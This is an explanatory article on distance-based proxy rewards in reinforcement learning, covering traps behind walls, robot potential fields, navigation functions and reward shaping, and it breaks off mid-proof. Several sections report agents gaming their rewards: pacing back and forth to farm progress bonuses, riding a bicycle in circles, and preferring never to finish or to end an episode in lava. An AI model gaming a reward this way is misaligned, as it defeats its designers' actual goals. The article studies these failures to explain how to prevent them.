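# Locally valid proxy rewards: when distance to a goal guides an agent in some places and misleads it in others

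## Rewards, proxies and distance to a goal

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much as it can of a numerical reward chosen by the system's designer. Often the reward that expresses exactly what the designer wants gives the agent very little to learn from, so the designer substitutes a more informative proxy. For a robot or simulated figure that has to get somewhere, the obvious proxy is straight-line distance to the goal, with the agent earning more the closer it is. This works well on open ground, but if there is a wall in between, the agent can get stuck against it because the way around starts with steps away from the goal.

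A reward like this is *locally valid*, meaning that it matches the designer's aim in some places and conflicts with it in others. "Locally valid" is a description rather than an established term. People who work on the problem speak of deception, local optima, local minima or Goodhart's law, depending on their field.

### An agent in a divided room

In a simple example, a wall with one opening near its left end runs across the middle of a rectangular room. The agent starts on the near side, and the goal is a spot on the far side, towards the right. The *state* is the information needed to predict what comes next, which here is the agent's position. The *actions* are steps in the four compass directions, and a step into the wall leaves the agent where it was.

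The robotics text *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes the interaction between an agent and its environment as a loop. At each time step the agent observes the state and selects an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The agent selects actions using its *policy*, which assigns a probability to each action in each state. It learns by changing the policy to increase the reward. An *episode* is one attempt, which ends when the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time.

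In *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026) trained agents in rooms like this one, using MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds. One room is nine squares by nine, with a single wall line and one opening. The agent starts in one corner, the goal is in the opposite corner, and an episode lasts at most 324 steps.

What the agent has to maximise is the *return*, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

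$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, illustrates the effect of discounting with $\gamma = 0.99$. A reward of 1 that is 15 steps ahead is then worth $0.99^{15}$, about 0.86, and the same reward 17 steps ahead is worth 0.84, so a short delay reduces its value slightly. At $\gamma = 0$ only the immediate reward counts. At $\gamma = 1$ delay doesn't reduce a reward's value, so if the only reward is at the goal, an agent that sets off the wrong way does as well as one that sets off the right way, provided it gets there eventually. Designers commonly pick a value close to 1.

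The *value function* of a policy, $V_\pi(s)$, is the return the agent can expect on average if it starts in state $s$ and follows the policy $\pi$ from then on. It therefore reflects all future rewards, not only the immediate one. A square right up against the wall may be a metre from the goal in a straight line and still have a low value, because the route around the wall is long. Suppose the reward is 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and the agent's moves always succeed. Under the best policy, a state $n$ steps from the goal then has value $\gamma^n$, so with $\gamma$ strictly between 0 and 1 the value falls with every extra step along the shortest open route. An agent that already had this function could reach the goal without planning, by repeatedly moving to the neighbouring square with the highest value. But the agent has to learn the function first, and a reward based on distance is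 in effect the designer's guess at its shape.

### Why designers pay for distance

The *true reward* expresses what the designer wants, which here is for the agent to reach the goal. Its simplest form is a *sparse reward*, which the agent receives only when it succeeds. In the MiniGrid room, an agent that reaches the goal earns 1 minus a deduction for the time taken, so it earns about 0.94 if it arrives after 20 steps. An agent that never arrives earns nothing. A sparse reward is easy to write because the designer only has to state the test for success.

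A reward given only at the goal is hard to learn from. Until the agent first reaches the goal, every episode returns zero, so an algorithm that learns by comparing outcomes can't distinguish near misses from hopeless attempts. The agent has to reach the goal the first time by wandering. If it picks each step at random from four directions, it will follow a particular 12-step route about once in 17 million tries. The odds of reaching the goal are much better in a small room, because many routes lead there and the agent gets many steps, but they worsen quickly as the route gets longer or the opening narrower.

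Some methods are designed for this situation, but they don't always work. *Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) tested several on a two-dimensional maze with 50-step episodes. Hindsight experience replay, which treats a failed attempt as a successful attempt to reach wherever the agent ended up, learned to reach the goal in one run out of five. A curiosity bonus, which rewards the agent for outcomes it failed to predict, did about as poorly, and a related bonus never led the agent to the goal. Five runs is a small sample, and results would differ on other mazes, but these failures show why a designer might want to give the agent some guidance.

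A *proxy reward* is a reward the agent gets in place of the true one, because it is easier to write down or to learn from. (When the designer adds extra reward along the way to speed up learning, the usual name is *reward shaping*.) *Straight-line distance*, or Euclidean distance, is a tempting proxy for anyone who knows where the agent and the goal are:

$$d(s,g) = \sqrt{(x - x_g)^2 + (y - y_g)^2}$$

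The formula needs only two pairs of coordinates, so nobody has to map the walls. The distance also changes with almost every step, so the agent gets some feedback from every attempt, including the failures. Trott and colleagues also note that many tasks already define success as coming within some radius of the goal, so the designer can reuse that distance function without knowing anything more about the task.

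*Path distance* is the length of the shortest route the agent can take, and the value function above depends on it. To compute it, the designer has to search a map. Path distance is never less than straight-line distance, and for an agent that can move in any direction the two are equal exactly when nothing blocks the line. On a grid with four directions of movement, the corresponding easily computed measure is Manhattan distance, the horizontal gap plus the vertical gap. Khabibullaev and Dandekar observe that the early experiments on potential-based shaping, a method that rewards changes in a state's estimated promise, used Manhattan distance on grids without walls. Manhattan distance equals path distance on such grids, so those experiments tested distance rewards in a setting where the easily computed measure was correct.

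Hlynsson and Wiskott (2021) point out in *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* that an agent that sees its surroundings only as images may have no access to its own coordinates. They argue for measuring distance by the number of actions the agent needs to reach the goal, and for estimating that number from experience. In effect, the agent learns the path distance instead of computing it from a map.

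Suppose an agent in the divided room always makes the move that brings it closest to the goal in straight-line distance, and stops when no move brings it closer. It succeeds from anywhere on the far side, but from the near side it succeeds only if its path happens to go through the opening. The *region of validity* of a proxy is the set of states from which following the proxy leads to success on the true task. If this agent starts outside that region, it ends up against the wall at the point nearest the goal, where a step forward does nothing and a step in any other direction increases the distance. Such a state is a *trap*, and the starting states that lead to it form its *basin of attraction*.

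The region where distance to the goal is a valid proxy depends on the agent as well as on the room. An agent that looks twenty moves ahead will walk round a short wall that stops an agent looking one move ahead, even though both have the same proxy. So it makes little sense to call a proxy valid in a region without saying how the agent uses it.

### Two ways to fail

An agent that stands against a wall has failed for one of two reasons, and they need different fixes. An observer can't tell from the agent's behavior alone which reason applies.

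One problem is that the proxy can reward the wrong behaviour. Suppose the designer rewards the agent for every step towards the goal and doesn't penalise steps away from it. The agent can then step back and forth, collecting a reward each time it steps forward, and may get more reward this way than by finishing the task. Murphy gives a similar example from football, in which an agent rewarded for touching the ball learns to touch it repeatedly instead of playing to win. This is *reward hacking*, in which the agent scores well on the proxy and badly on the true reward. A better learning algorithm doesn't fix the problem, since it will find the loop sooner.

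In the other case, the behaviour that maximises the proxy is the right one, but the learner never finds it. Trott and colleagues study a distance reward with this problem. At the end of an episode, the agent receives 1 if it is within the required radius of the goal, and otherwise it receives minus its remaining distance. Reaching the goal earns the highest score, so the proxy and the true reward have the same best outcome. The researchers trained an agent on this reward in their maze with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy through a series of small changes. The agent failed to reach the goal in all five runs. It learned to go down a corridor at the top of the maze that took it closer to the goal, and it kept doing so because slightly different policies ended slightly further away and earned less reward.

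This second failure can occur even with potential-based shaping, which provably leaves the best policy unchanged but does not guarantee that the agent learns it faster. Khabibullaev and Dandekar used the method with straight-line distance in a room where a line of lava replaces the wall and ends the episode on contact. Over ten runs per condition, they detected no gain in learning speed over the sparse reward alone.

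A thought experiment distinguishes a faulty proxy from a faulty search. In it, a perfect planner with a full map and unlimited time to think pursues the proxy reward. If the planner goes to the goal, the proxy was fine and the learner's search was at fault, so more exploration or computing power might be enough. If the planner shuttles back and forth instead, the designer has to change the reward.

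With the same wall and distance measure, the discount factor $\gamma$ can determine whether staying at the wall is the best policy under the agent's reward. Suppose the reward at each step is minus the agent's straight-line distance to the goal. If $\gamma = 0$, only the next reward counts, so an agent already at the wall does best by staying there, and the planner would stay too. If $\gamma$ is close to 1 and the agent has plenty of time, walking round the wall earns a higher total discounted reward, despite lower rewards at first. An agent that still stays at the wall is then missing a better policy under the same reward.

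Murphy distinguishes between a misspecified reward and a correct reward that is hard to optimise because the agent almost never receives it. Sparse rewards have the second problem. A designer who replaces a sparse reward with a distance reward is trying to solve a search problem, but may create a different one. Whether the replacement is worthwhile depends largely on where the walls are.

### What different fields call it

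Researchers in evolutionary computation describe some problems as *deceptive*. Their algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, score each with a fitness function, and breed the next generation from the high scorers. In 1987, David Goldberg originally defined a problem as deceptive if small genetic building blocks, when combined, do not lead to the best overall solution. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, use the word more loosely, for any problem in which a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls their fingers apart. To get free, the wearer must first push their fingers together, which looks like the opposite of progress.

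In 1995, Jones and Forrest proposed gauging the difficulty of a problem by how closely fitness tracks the real distance to the goal. In the room, this means measuring how closely straight-line distance tracks path distance. Researchers disagreed about how much deception matters. Some thought the field made too much of it, while another concluded that only problems with some deception are challenging at all.

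Lehman and Stanley blame the objective function rather than the search algorithm. This conflicts slightly with the idea that the proxy is good and the learner is poor, but the disagreement is mostly about emphasis. In the divided room, either a more thorough search or a better measure of distance would, on its own, get the agent through the opening.

Reinforcement learning researchers commonly use the term *local optimum* for a policy that no small change improves, although a better policy exists elsewhere. Trott and colleagues use "basin of attraction" for a set of policies from which further training leads to the same bad end point, whereas a basin in the geometry of the room is a set of starting positions.

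Roboticists say *local minimum* because they usually minimise a cost or an energy, whereas reinforcement learning maximises a reward. The term is common in potential field methods, which simulate forces that attract the robot to the goal and repel it from obstacles. The robot moves in the direction of the combined force and can stop short of the goal, at a point where the forces cancel. Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, acknowledged that the approach was elegant and simple, but argued from a mathematical analysis that its shortcomings were inherent in the principle.

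Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what their designers intend, have borrowed *Goodhart's law* from economics. The law is that a measure stops being a good measure when people turn it into a target. Alignment researchers mostly cite it with reward hacking in mind, where strong optimisation of the proxy causes the trouble. The law fits the agent at the wall less well, at least when the proxy's best policy leads to the goal, because that agent has optimised its proxy too little.

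## Where straight-line distance points the right way

In a grid small enough to check by hand, we can see which starting positions behind a wall still let an agent reach the goal by following straight-line distance, and why there are so few.

### A seven-by-seven grid

In a 7×7 grid, (4,2) is the cell in the fourth column from the left and the second row from the bottom. A wall fills column 4 except for an opening at (4,2), and the goal is at (7,4). The agent can step up, down, left or right. Like the agent in the divided room, it always takes the move that most reduces its straight-line distance to the goal, and stops when no move reduces it.

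At (1,1), for example, the distance is $\sqrt{6^2 + 3^2} = \sqrt{45}$, about 6.7. A step right would reduce it to $\sqrt{34}$, about 5.8, while a step up would reduce it only to $\sqrt{40}$, about 6.3, so the agent steps right. The table gives the distance and the agent's move for every near-side cell and for the opening.

| Row | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 6.7 → | 5.8 → | 5.0 ↓ | wall |
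| 6 | 6.3 → | 5.4 → | 4.5 ↓ | wall |
| 5 | 6.1 → | 5.1 → | 4.1 ↓ | wall |
| 4 | 6.0 → | 5.0 → | 4.0 stop | wall |
| 3 | 6.1 → | 5.1 → | 4.1 ↑ | wall |
| 2 | 6.3 → | 5.4 → | 4.5 → | 3.6 → |
| 1 | 6.7 → | 5.8 → | 5.0 ↑ | wall |

In columns 1 and 2 the agent always moves right. The goal is at least five columns and at most three rows away, and a step along the longer gap reduces the distance more. Every agent therefore reaches column 3 in its starting row.

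In row 2, the agent then walks straight through the opening. In row 1, the wall stops it from moving right at (3,1), and its best remaining move is up to (3,2), which happens to be beside the opening. From there, a step right reduces the distance to 3.6 and a step up only to 4.1, so the agent goes through. Nothing blocks it on the far side, and each move brings it closer to the goal until it arrives.

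In rows 3 to 7 the agent also meets the wall in column 3, then moves up or down to row 4, the goal's row. At (3,4) it is 4 away from the goal. A step left would increase the distance to 5, and a step up or down to $\sqrt{17}$, about 4.1. So the agent stops, and (3,4) is a trap.

Of the 21 cells to the left of the wall, the 6 in rows 1 and 2 lead to the goal, and the other 15 form the trap's basin of attraction. Those 6 cells, the opening, and the cells on the far side make up the region of validity, which contains 28 of the grid's 43 open cells.

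### Many good steps, few arrivals

The path distance from a near-side cell is the number of steps to the opening plus the five steps from there to the goal:

$$(4-x) + |y-2| + 5$$

The path distance from (3,4) is 8, twice the straight-line distance. In 19 of the 21 near-side cells, the agent's move shortens the path distance by one step. This includes row 7, where the agent ends up in the trap, because moving right and then down brings it nearer the opening. The exceptions are (3,3), where the agent moves up and lengthens its route from 7 steps to 8, and (3,4), where it stops.

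The proxy gives the right move in 90% of the cells but gets the agent to the goal from only 29% of them. Random mistakes alone would produce a smaller gap. The opening is about four steps away on average, and if each step independently had a 19 in 21 chance of being right, an agent would get four in a row right about two-thirds of the time. The actual success rate is much lower because the routes converge at the two bad cells, and all 15 failing starts lead to (3,4).

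If the designer corrects the reward only at (3,4), the agent steps down to (3,3), where the reward still leads it back up. It moves back and forth between the two cells, and no additional start succeeds. Correcting only (3,3) lets the three starts in row 3 succeed but leaves the other twelve stuck. With both corrections, all 21 starts succeed.

Average agreement also depends on which agent's behaviour the designer averages over. An agent that wanders evenly over the near side is in a cell with a good move about 90% of the time, whereas the greedy agent may spend most of its episode at (3,4).

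Moving the opening changes the results without any change to the reward:

| Row of the opening | Near-side cells where the move shortens the path | Near-side starts that reach the goal |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 21 | 21 |
| 3 | 20 | 9 |
| 2 | 19 | 6 |
| 1 | 18 | 3 |

Openings in rows 5, 6 and 7 mirror those in rows 3, 2 and 1. With the opening in row 3, a single bad cell stops twelve starts. The reward formula is the same in every row of the table, so its validity depends on both the reward and the environment. Environments often vary during training. In the MiniGrid rooms that Khabibullaev and Dandekar used, the software generates a new map at every reset, so the region where straight-line distance works can change from one episode to the next.

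The size of the error in straight-line distance is also a poor predictor of whether the agent moves correctly. The error is largest at (1,7), where the straight-line distance is 6.7 and the path distance is 13, yet the agent's move there is correct. At (3,3) the error is less than half as large, but the move is wrong. A greedy agent only compares neighbouring cells, so it needs the proxy to rank them correctly, which the proxy can do even if its estimates are far too low everywhere.

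In *Search-Space Characterization for Real-time Heuristic Search*, Huntley and Bulitko (2013) measured, among other things, the probability that a hill-climbing agent can get from one randomly chosen state to another on video-game maps. Like the agent in the grid, theirs moves to the neighbour with the lowest estimated distance to the goal and gives up when no neighbour is better. They used a distance estimate that ignores obstacles and took 10 samples of 20,000 states from each of 20 maps from four commercial games.

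Across the samples, the hill-climber's chance of success had a rank correlation of −0.54 with the average error of the estimate, so larger errors tended to go with more failures, but only moderately. (Rank correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how consistently two quantities rise and fall together.) The same average error was an excellent predictor for a different agent, one that corrects its estimates as it travels, with a correlation of 0.945 with how often that agent had to revisit states. That agent has to correct the accumulated error before it can leave a bad region, whereas one wrongly ranked neighbour in the wrong place can make the hill-climber fail.

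### How deep the trap is

To get from (3,4) to the opening, the agent has to go down to (3,3), at distance 4.12 from the goal, then down to (3,2), at $\sqrt{20}$ or about 4.47, and then right into the opening, at 3.61. Its distance to the goal has to rise by 0.47 before the third move brings it closer than it was in the trap.

The trap also depends on where the opening is. If the opening is in row 3, the agent can escape in two moves, and its distance from the goal peaks at 4.12. If it is in row 1, escaping takes five moves and the distance peaks at 5. After four of those moves the agent is in the opening, at a distance of 4.24, which is still further from the goal than when it was stuck.

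Which of these numbers matters depends on the agent. Neither matters for the greedy agent, because any increase in distance stops it, whether 0.12 or 1. Only the number of moves matters for an agent that looks several moves ahead. The height matters for an agent that sometimes accepts a slightly worse position.

The maze in *Scalable Option Learning in High-Throughput Environments* (2025) has the same structure. The start and the goal are fixed, the reward is the change in straight-line distance, and the agent must first move away from the goal. The paper describes the result as a local optimum that is difficult to escape.

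In real-time search, where an agent has to choose each move within a fixed computing time, researchers call a region that can trap the agent a *heuristic depression*. Hernández and Baier (2014), in *Avoiding and Escaping Depressions in Real-Time Heuristic Search*, describe it as a bounded region where the distance estimates are inaccurate compared with those on its border. Toru Ishida had earlier defined it more exactly as a connected set of states whose estimates are all less than or equal to those of the surrounding states.

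By Ishida's definition, the depression in the grid consists of the four cells from (3,3) to (3,6). It excludes (3,2) because that cell is next to the opening, where the distance is lower. The basin of attraction is larger, at 15 cells, because agents also walk into the depression from outside. Counting only cells with suspiciously low values would therefore underestimate how many starts fail.

Huntley and Bulitko measured the width of depressions, which is the number of states in them, and their capacity, which is the sum of those states' depths. The hill-climber's chance of success correlated at −0.61 with width but only −0.18 with capacity. This may be because a shallow depression is as bad as a deep one for an agent that never accepts a worse position, although correlations across maps can't establish the reason.

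### Potential fields in robotics

Roboticists ran into these traps in the 1980s. At the time, avoiding collisions was usually the job of a planner that computed a complete path in advance, and such planners were far slower than the robot's motors. Khatib (1986), in *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance for Manipulators and Mobile Robots*, wanted the fast, low-level controller to do more of the work. The potential in his *artificial potential field* has one term for the goal's attraction and one for an obstacle's repulsion:

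$$U(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}k_p\,\lVert x - x_d\rVert^2 + U_O(x)$$

$$U_O(x) = \begin{cases}\tfrac{1}{2}\,\eta\left(\dfrac{1}{\rho} - \dfrac{1}{\rho_0}\right)^2 & \text{if } \rho \le \rho_0\\[2mm] 0 & \text{if } \rho > \rho_0\end{cases}$$

Here $x$ is the robot's position, $x_d$ is the goal, and $\rho$ is the shortest distance to the obstacle. The obstacle has no effect beyond the range $\rho_0$. The constant $k_p$ sets the strength of the attraction, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the repulsion. The controller pushes the robot in the direction that reduces $U$ fastest. Khatib demonstrated the method on an industrial robot arm, with a control loop that ran 225 times a second and a vision system that tracked moving obstacles.

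The attractive term is the square of the straight-line distance multiplied by a constant, so alone it pulls the robot straight towards the goal, as in the grid. The repulsive term keeps the robot from hitting the wall but doesn't necessarily help it get round. If a robot approaches a long flat wall head-on, the nearest point of the wall is straight ahead, and the repulsion pushes straight back. In row 4 of the grid, the robot would come to rest just left of the wall, where the two forces balance and no force pushes it sideways towards the opening.

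Khatib acknowledged that such local minima can occur in cluttered environments. He attributed them to the method's "local perspective" and thought special procedures for escaping them would be only partly effective. He preferred to have a slower planner choose intermediate goals and let the field handle the movement between them. In the grid, one intermediate goal at (4,2) would let the agent reach the final goal from all 15 failing starts, but the planner has to know where the opening is to place it.

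Koren and Borenstein list four problems with potential fields. The best known is traps, which they say are typically caused by dead ends and U-shaped obstacles. Another is that a robot can fail to pass through openings. When it approaches a door, both sides of the frame repel it, and the combined repulsion points straight away from the gap. The robot may turn away from a door it could fit through, depending on how strongly the goal attracts it. In the grid, this could make the agent fail from the six starts where straight-line distance alone works. So a term that makes the proxy safer near walls can also shrink the region where it is valid.

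Koren and Borenstein worked with CARMEL, a 125 kg robot with a top speed of 0.8 metres per second. When it got stuck, their software detected this and called a global path planner to produce a new route from the available information. They eventually gave up potential fields altogether, partly because of traps and partly because the robot swung from side to side at speed when it was next to obstacles or in narrow corridors. They thought other researchers had missed this swinging because those researchers worked in simulation or with slow robots.

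### Potentials without traps

A potential with no minimum except at the goal is called a *navigation function*. *Navigation functions* (LaValle, 2020) gives three conditions for one on a grid. The potential is zero at the goal. It is infinite at exactly those states from which the goal is unreachable. From every other state, the greedy move leads to a state with a lower potential, which rules out traps.

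Path distance meets all three conditions. In the 7×7 grid it is 8 at (3,4), 7 at (3,3), 6 at (3,2) and 5 in the opening, so an agent that follows it walks out of the former trap. The agent succeeds from all 21 near-side starts, whichever row the opening is in, as long as the designer recomputes the distances for the new map.

The numbers don't have to be distances, though. LaValle gives the example of an airport terminal where the gate numbers increase with distance from the exit. A passenger who wants to leave can walk towards the lower numbers without knowing how far apart the gates are.

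A real robot moves continuously, so its controller needs a smooth function whose slope it can convert into forces. Koditschek (1987), in *Exact robot navigation by means of potential functions*, gave topological arguments that potentials with a single minimum exist for flat regions with arbitrary fixed obstacles, and constructed some for discs with smaller discs removed. The following year, Rimon and Koditschek (1988), in *Exact robot navigation using cost functions*, extended the construction to any number of round obstacles in a round workspace, in any number of dimensions. They required four properties:

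- The function is smooth, in the strong sense that mathematicians call analytic.
- It has exactly one minimum, at the goal.
- It has the same maximum value, 1, all along the walls and obstacles, so a robot that moves downhill never hits them.
- Wherever its slope is zero, its curvature is not zero in any direction, which rules out plateaus.

Their function is

$$\varphi(q) = \frac{\gamma}{\left(\gamma^k + \beta\right)^{1/k}}, \qquad \gamma = \lVert q - q_d\rVert^2, \qquad \beta = \beta_0\,\beta_1\cdots\beta_M$$

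where $q$ is the robot's position and $q_d$ the goal. The factor $\beta_0 = \rho_0^2 - \lVert q\rVert^2$ is zero at the outer wall, which now has radius $\rho_0$. Each obstacle $j$, with centre $q_j$ and radius $\rho_j$, contributes a factor $\beta_j = \lVert q - q_j\rVert^2 - \rho_j^2$, which is zero at its surface. At the goal $\gamma$ is zero, and so is $\varphi$. At any wall or obstacle $\beta$ is zero, and $\varphi$ is therefore 1.

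Straight-line distance is still in the formula, as $\gamma$, and the whole number $k$ controls how strongly it dominates. If $k$ is too small, traps can remain, but Rimon and Koditschek proved that every workspace of this kind has a threshold above which any $k$ leaves no traps. As $k$ increases, the places away from the goal where the slope is zero move towards the surfaces of the obstacles. There, a robot can always reduce the potential by sliding sideways round the obstacle, so these places are saddle points, where the potential is lowest along one direction and highest along another, and not minima.

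LaValle explains in *Navigation function in the sense of Rimon-Koditschek* (2020) that no smooth function can avoid such saddle points in a space with free-standing obstacles. Suppose a pillar stands between the robot and the goal. The robot passes it on the left from some starting positions and on the right from others. If it starts exactly on the line between these two regions, it can get stuck at the saddle point. The guarantee covers "almost all" starting positions because this line has no area. A robot is very unlikely to start on it, and a small disturbance is enough to push it off. The 7×7 grid has no free-standing obstacle, since both parts of its wall are attached to the edge, so a smooth version of that room would not need a saddle point.

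### What the designer has to know

A designer needs only two positions to compute straight-line distance. To write down the function above, the designer also needs the centre and radius of every obstacle, and has to be sure that no obstacle touches another or the outer wall.

Even then, the formula only covers round obstacles. For other shapes, the designer needs a change of coordinates that deforms the real space into a model with round obstacles. Koditschek and Rimon (1990), in *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary*, showed that a navigation function on the model then carries over to the real space. They also pointed out that smooth navigation functions exist on any smooth manifold, a very general class of spaces, but this result doesn't give designers a way to construct one.

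Rimon and Koditschek (1990), in *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces*, worked out the change of coordinates for obstacles made of overlapping star-shaped pieces. A shape is star-shaped if it contains a point that can be joined to every other point in the shape by a straight line that stays inside it. The designer must supply the centre of each piece, a formula for its boundary, a list of which pieces overlap, and bounds on features such as the clearance between obstacles. The computation grows manageably with the complexity of the shapes but, in the worst case, exponentially with the number of independent ways the robot can move.

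They called the assumption of perfect advance information "obviously unrealistic" and meant to relax it in later work. They also had to assume that the goal was reachable. Their later paper *Exact Robot Navigation Using Artificial Potential Functions* (1992) describes a navigation function as encoding "complete information about the freespace and goal". The function is useful because it encodes all this information, but building it requires having the information in advance.

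Other constructions need similar knowledge. *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* presents a family of potentials with no local minima even in clutter, but it also assumes a known environment. Path distance on a grid needs no special formula, but the map has to cover every cell. In *Grid-Based Navigation Functions for Motion Planning* (LaValle, 2020), the recommended resolution for a mobile robot is usually 50 to 100 points per axis, because the function has to give a suitable action wherever the robot ends up. That is at most 10,000 cells in two dimensions, but an arm with six joints would need more than 15 billion even at 50 points per joint.

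In *Feedback-Based Mobile Robot Navigation in 3-D Environments Using Artificial Potential Functions*, Lang and Rimon (2026) call the coordinate changes "highly environment dependent" and computationally demanding. They avoid these changes by building navigation functions directly for three-dimensional spaces that contain spheres and capped cylinders, including pairs that intersect, and tested the functions in simulation. The designer still has to enter the position and dimensions of each obstacle. Lang and Rimon also cite several extensions to partly known environments, where the robot's sensors supply some of the information that the original method required in advance.

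## Three ways to pay for distance and the behaviour each one favours

A designer without a map has only straight-line distance to work with, and how they turn it into reward can change which behaviour is best. On the 7×7 grid, a penalty for distance can make walking round the wall the best choice for an agent in the trap at (3,4), while a bonus for progress makes it best to pace back and forth forever. Potential-based shaping leaves the best policy the same as it was under the original reward.

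In the calculations below, the agent can stand still by pushing against the wall, the reward for the first move counts in full, and the episode ends at the goal.

### A penalty at every step

The simplest scheme penalizes the agent after every move by its new distance from the goal. Standing still at (3,4) brings a penalty of 4 per move. The walk to the goal takes eight moves, and the first two, down to (3,3) and (3,2), each bring a penalty greater than 4. The agent then goes through the opening, and the penalty shrinks with every move.

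| Moves counted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost of standing still | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 32 |
| Total cost of walking to the goal | 4.12 | 8.60 | 12.20 | 15.03 | 19.68 |

An agent that adds up its next three rewards stays where it is, because walking's total is still 0.2 lower after three steps. An agent that adds up four or more rewards walks. If the agent discounts future rewards instead of ignoring those beyond a fixed number of steps, the two options are equal at a discount factor of about 0.44. At 0.99, the total discounted penalty is 400 for standing still forever and about 19 for walking.

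With the opening in row 1 instead of row 2, the agent has to take seven moves into account before walking is worthwhile, and the discount factor has to be above roughly two-thirds. A longer wall would raise both thresholds.

Even a very patient agent doesn't necessarily take the shortest route under this penalty, because a move far from the goal incurs a larger penalty than a move close to it. Six moves at an average distance of 5 give a total penalty of 30, while eight moves at an average distance of 3 give 24. In a room with two openings, the agent might therefore take the longer route, but it would still reach the goal, which may be all the designer cares about.

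The sign of the reward matters more. Suppose the designer rewards closeness by giving 10 minus the distance after every move, which adds a constant 10 to each reward. An agent at (7,3), directly below the goal, can then push against the outer wall and collect 9 per move, for a discounted total of 900 at a discount factor of 0.99. Stepping onto the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode, so the agent does better by never finishing. Knox states in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* that adding a constant to the reward is safe if all possible trajectories from a given state have the same length. Tasks that end at a goal don't meet this condition.

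A pure penalty has the opposite defect, because the agent can reduce its total penalty by ending the episode in any way. If the wall were lava, which ends the episode, an agent at (3,4) could step into it and receive a penalty of 3 for the lava cell's distance, instead of a total of 19 for the walk to the goal. A reward of 1 at the goal is far too small to make up the difference, so stepping into the lava would be the best policy.

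### A bonus for progress

In symbols, the bonus that pays for steps towards the goal and charges nothing for steps away is

$$F_N(s,s') = \max\bigl(0,\; d(s,g) - d(s',g)\bigr)$$

From (3,4), the agent can step left to (2,4), which earns nothing, and step back, which earns 1. It can repeat this for as long as the episode lasts, earning 1 point every two moves. If it walks to the goal instead, the first two moves earn nothing and the other six earn a total of 4.47, the distance from (3,2) to the goal. The agent collects that total only once, while pacing has earned 5 by the tenth move.

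Making the agent more patient fixed the problem with the distance penalty, but it doesn't help with the progress bonus. Pacing earns more than walking to the goal at every discount factor above 0, and the gap widens as the agent gets more patient. At a discount factor of 0.99, pacing is worth about 50 and the walk about 4.3. For the walk to be worth as much as pacing, the designer would have to add a reward of about 49 at the goal.

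Khabibullaev and Dandekar give a formula for the bonus that an agent earns on any closed loop of $L$ moves:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{L-1} F_N(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{t=0}^{L-1}\bigl|d(s_{t+1},g) - d(s_t,g)\bigr|$$

A loop ends as far from the goal as it began, so the total decrease in distance along it equals the total increase. The bonus rewards only the decreases, which make up half of the total change, so every loop on which the distance changes earns something. If the agent repeats a loop of $L$ moves forever, its discounted total is at most the earnings of one lap divided by $1-\gamma^L$. For the two-move loop beside the wall, that limit is $1/(1-0.99^2)$, or about 50.

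This argument holds even when the distance is correct. If the formula used path distance, the agent could still earn 1 every two moves by pacing between (3,3) and (3,4), which are 7 and 8 steps from the goal, without ever reaching it.

The best-known case comes from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (Randløv and Alstrøm, 1998), in which an agent had to keep a bicycle upright and ride it to a goal. The first experiments rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal and didn't punish it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point. If the goal lies outside such a circle, the loop formula gives 40 to 100 metres of rewarded progress per lap, equal to the circle's diameter, and the same amount of unpunished retreat.

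Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the bicycle problem to a short row of states. Every move gives a reward of −1, and every move towards the goal adds 3. A move forward therefore yields 2 and a move back yields −1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it steps forward and back. A penalty per move stops this looping only if it is large enough. In the 7×7 grid, pacing earns an average of half a point per move, so any penalty above that would make pacing lose points.

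Knox discusses a simplified form of the same bonus, which gives 1 for a move towards the goal and 0 for any other move, and then a version that gives 0 for a move towards the goal and −1 for any other. In the second version the agent can't gain by going in loops, because no move earns a positive reward. From (3,4) the walk totals −2 and standing still gets −1 every move, so the agent leaves the trap. It now minimises the number of moves that don't approach the goal, and Knox asks what happens if the designer has misjudged which moves those are. Straight-line distance misclassifies some moves whenever there is a wall, and the agent may then take a long detour to avoid a single useful step backwards.

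Knox's slides also report that 13 of 19 published papers on training self-driving cars added some kind of shaping to their rewards. Knox and colleagues examined eight of those 13 closely and found that none used a recognised method for keeping the best policy unchanged. They also found that seven of nine reward functions gave a higher total to a car that drives well and crashes halfway than to one that stays parked. In Knox's illustration, four steps of progress add 4 points and the crash subtracts only 1. This failure differs from circling, but both happen because the agent keeps the reward it collected on the way, whatever happens next.

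### Paying the change in a potential

The obvious repair is to charge for retreat at the same rate as the bonus for progress. The agent that paces beside the wall then loses 1 on the way out and gains 1 on the way back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found the exact form that this repair should take when the agent discounts. The designer gives every state a potential $\Phi(s)$, and each move from $s$ to $s'$ earns, in addition to the true reward,

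$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

The first half of their theorem is that this addition never changes which policies are best, regardless of how good the potential is, how the environment works or what the true reward is.

The proof takes a few lines. Along a trajectory $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

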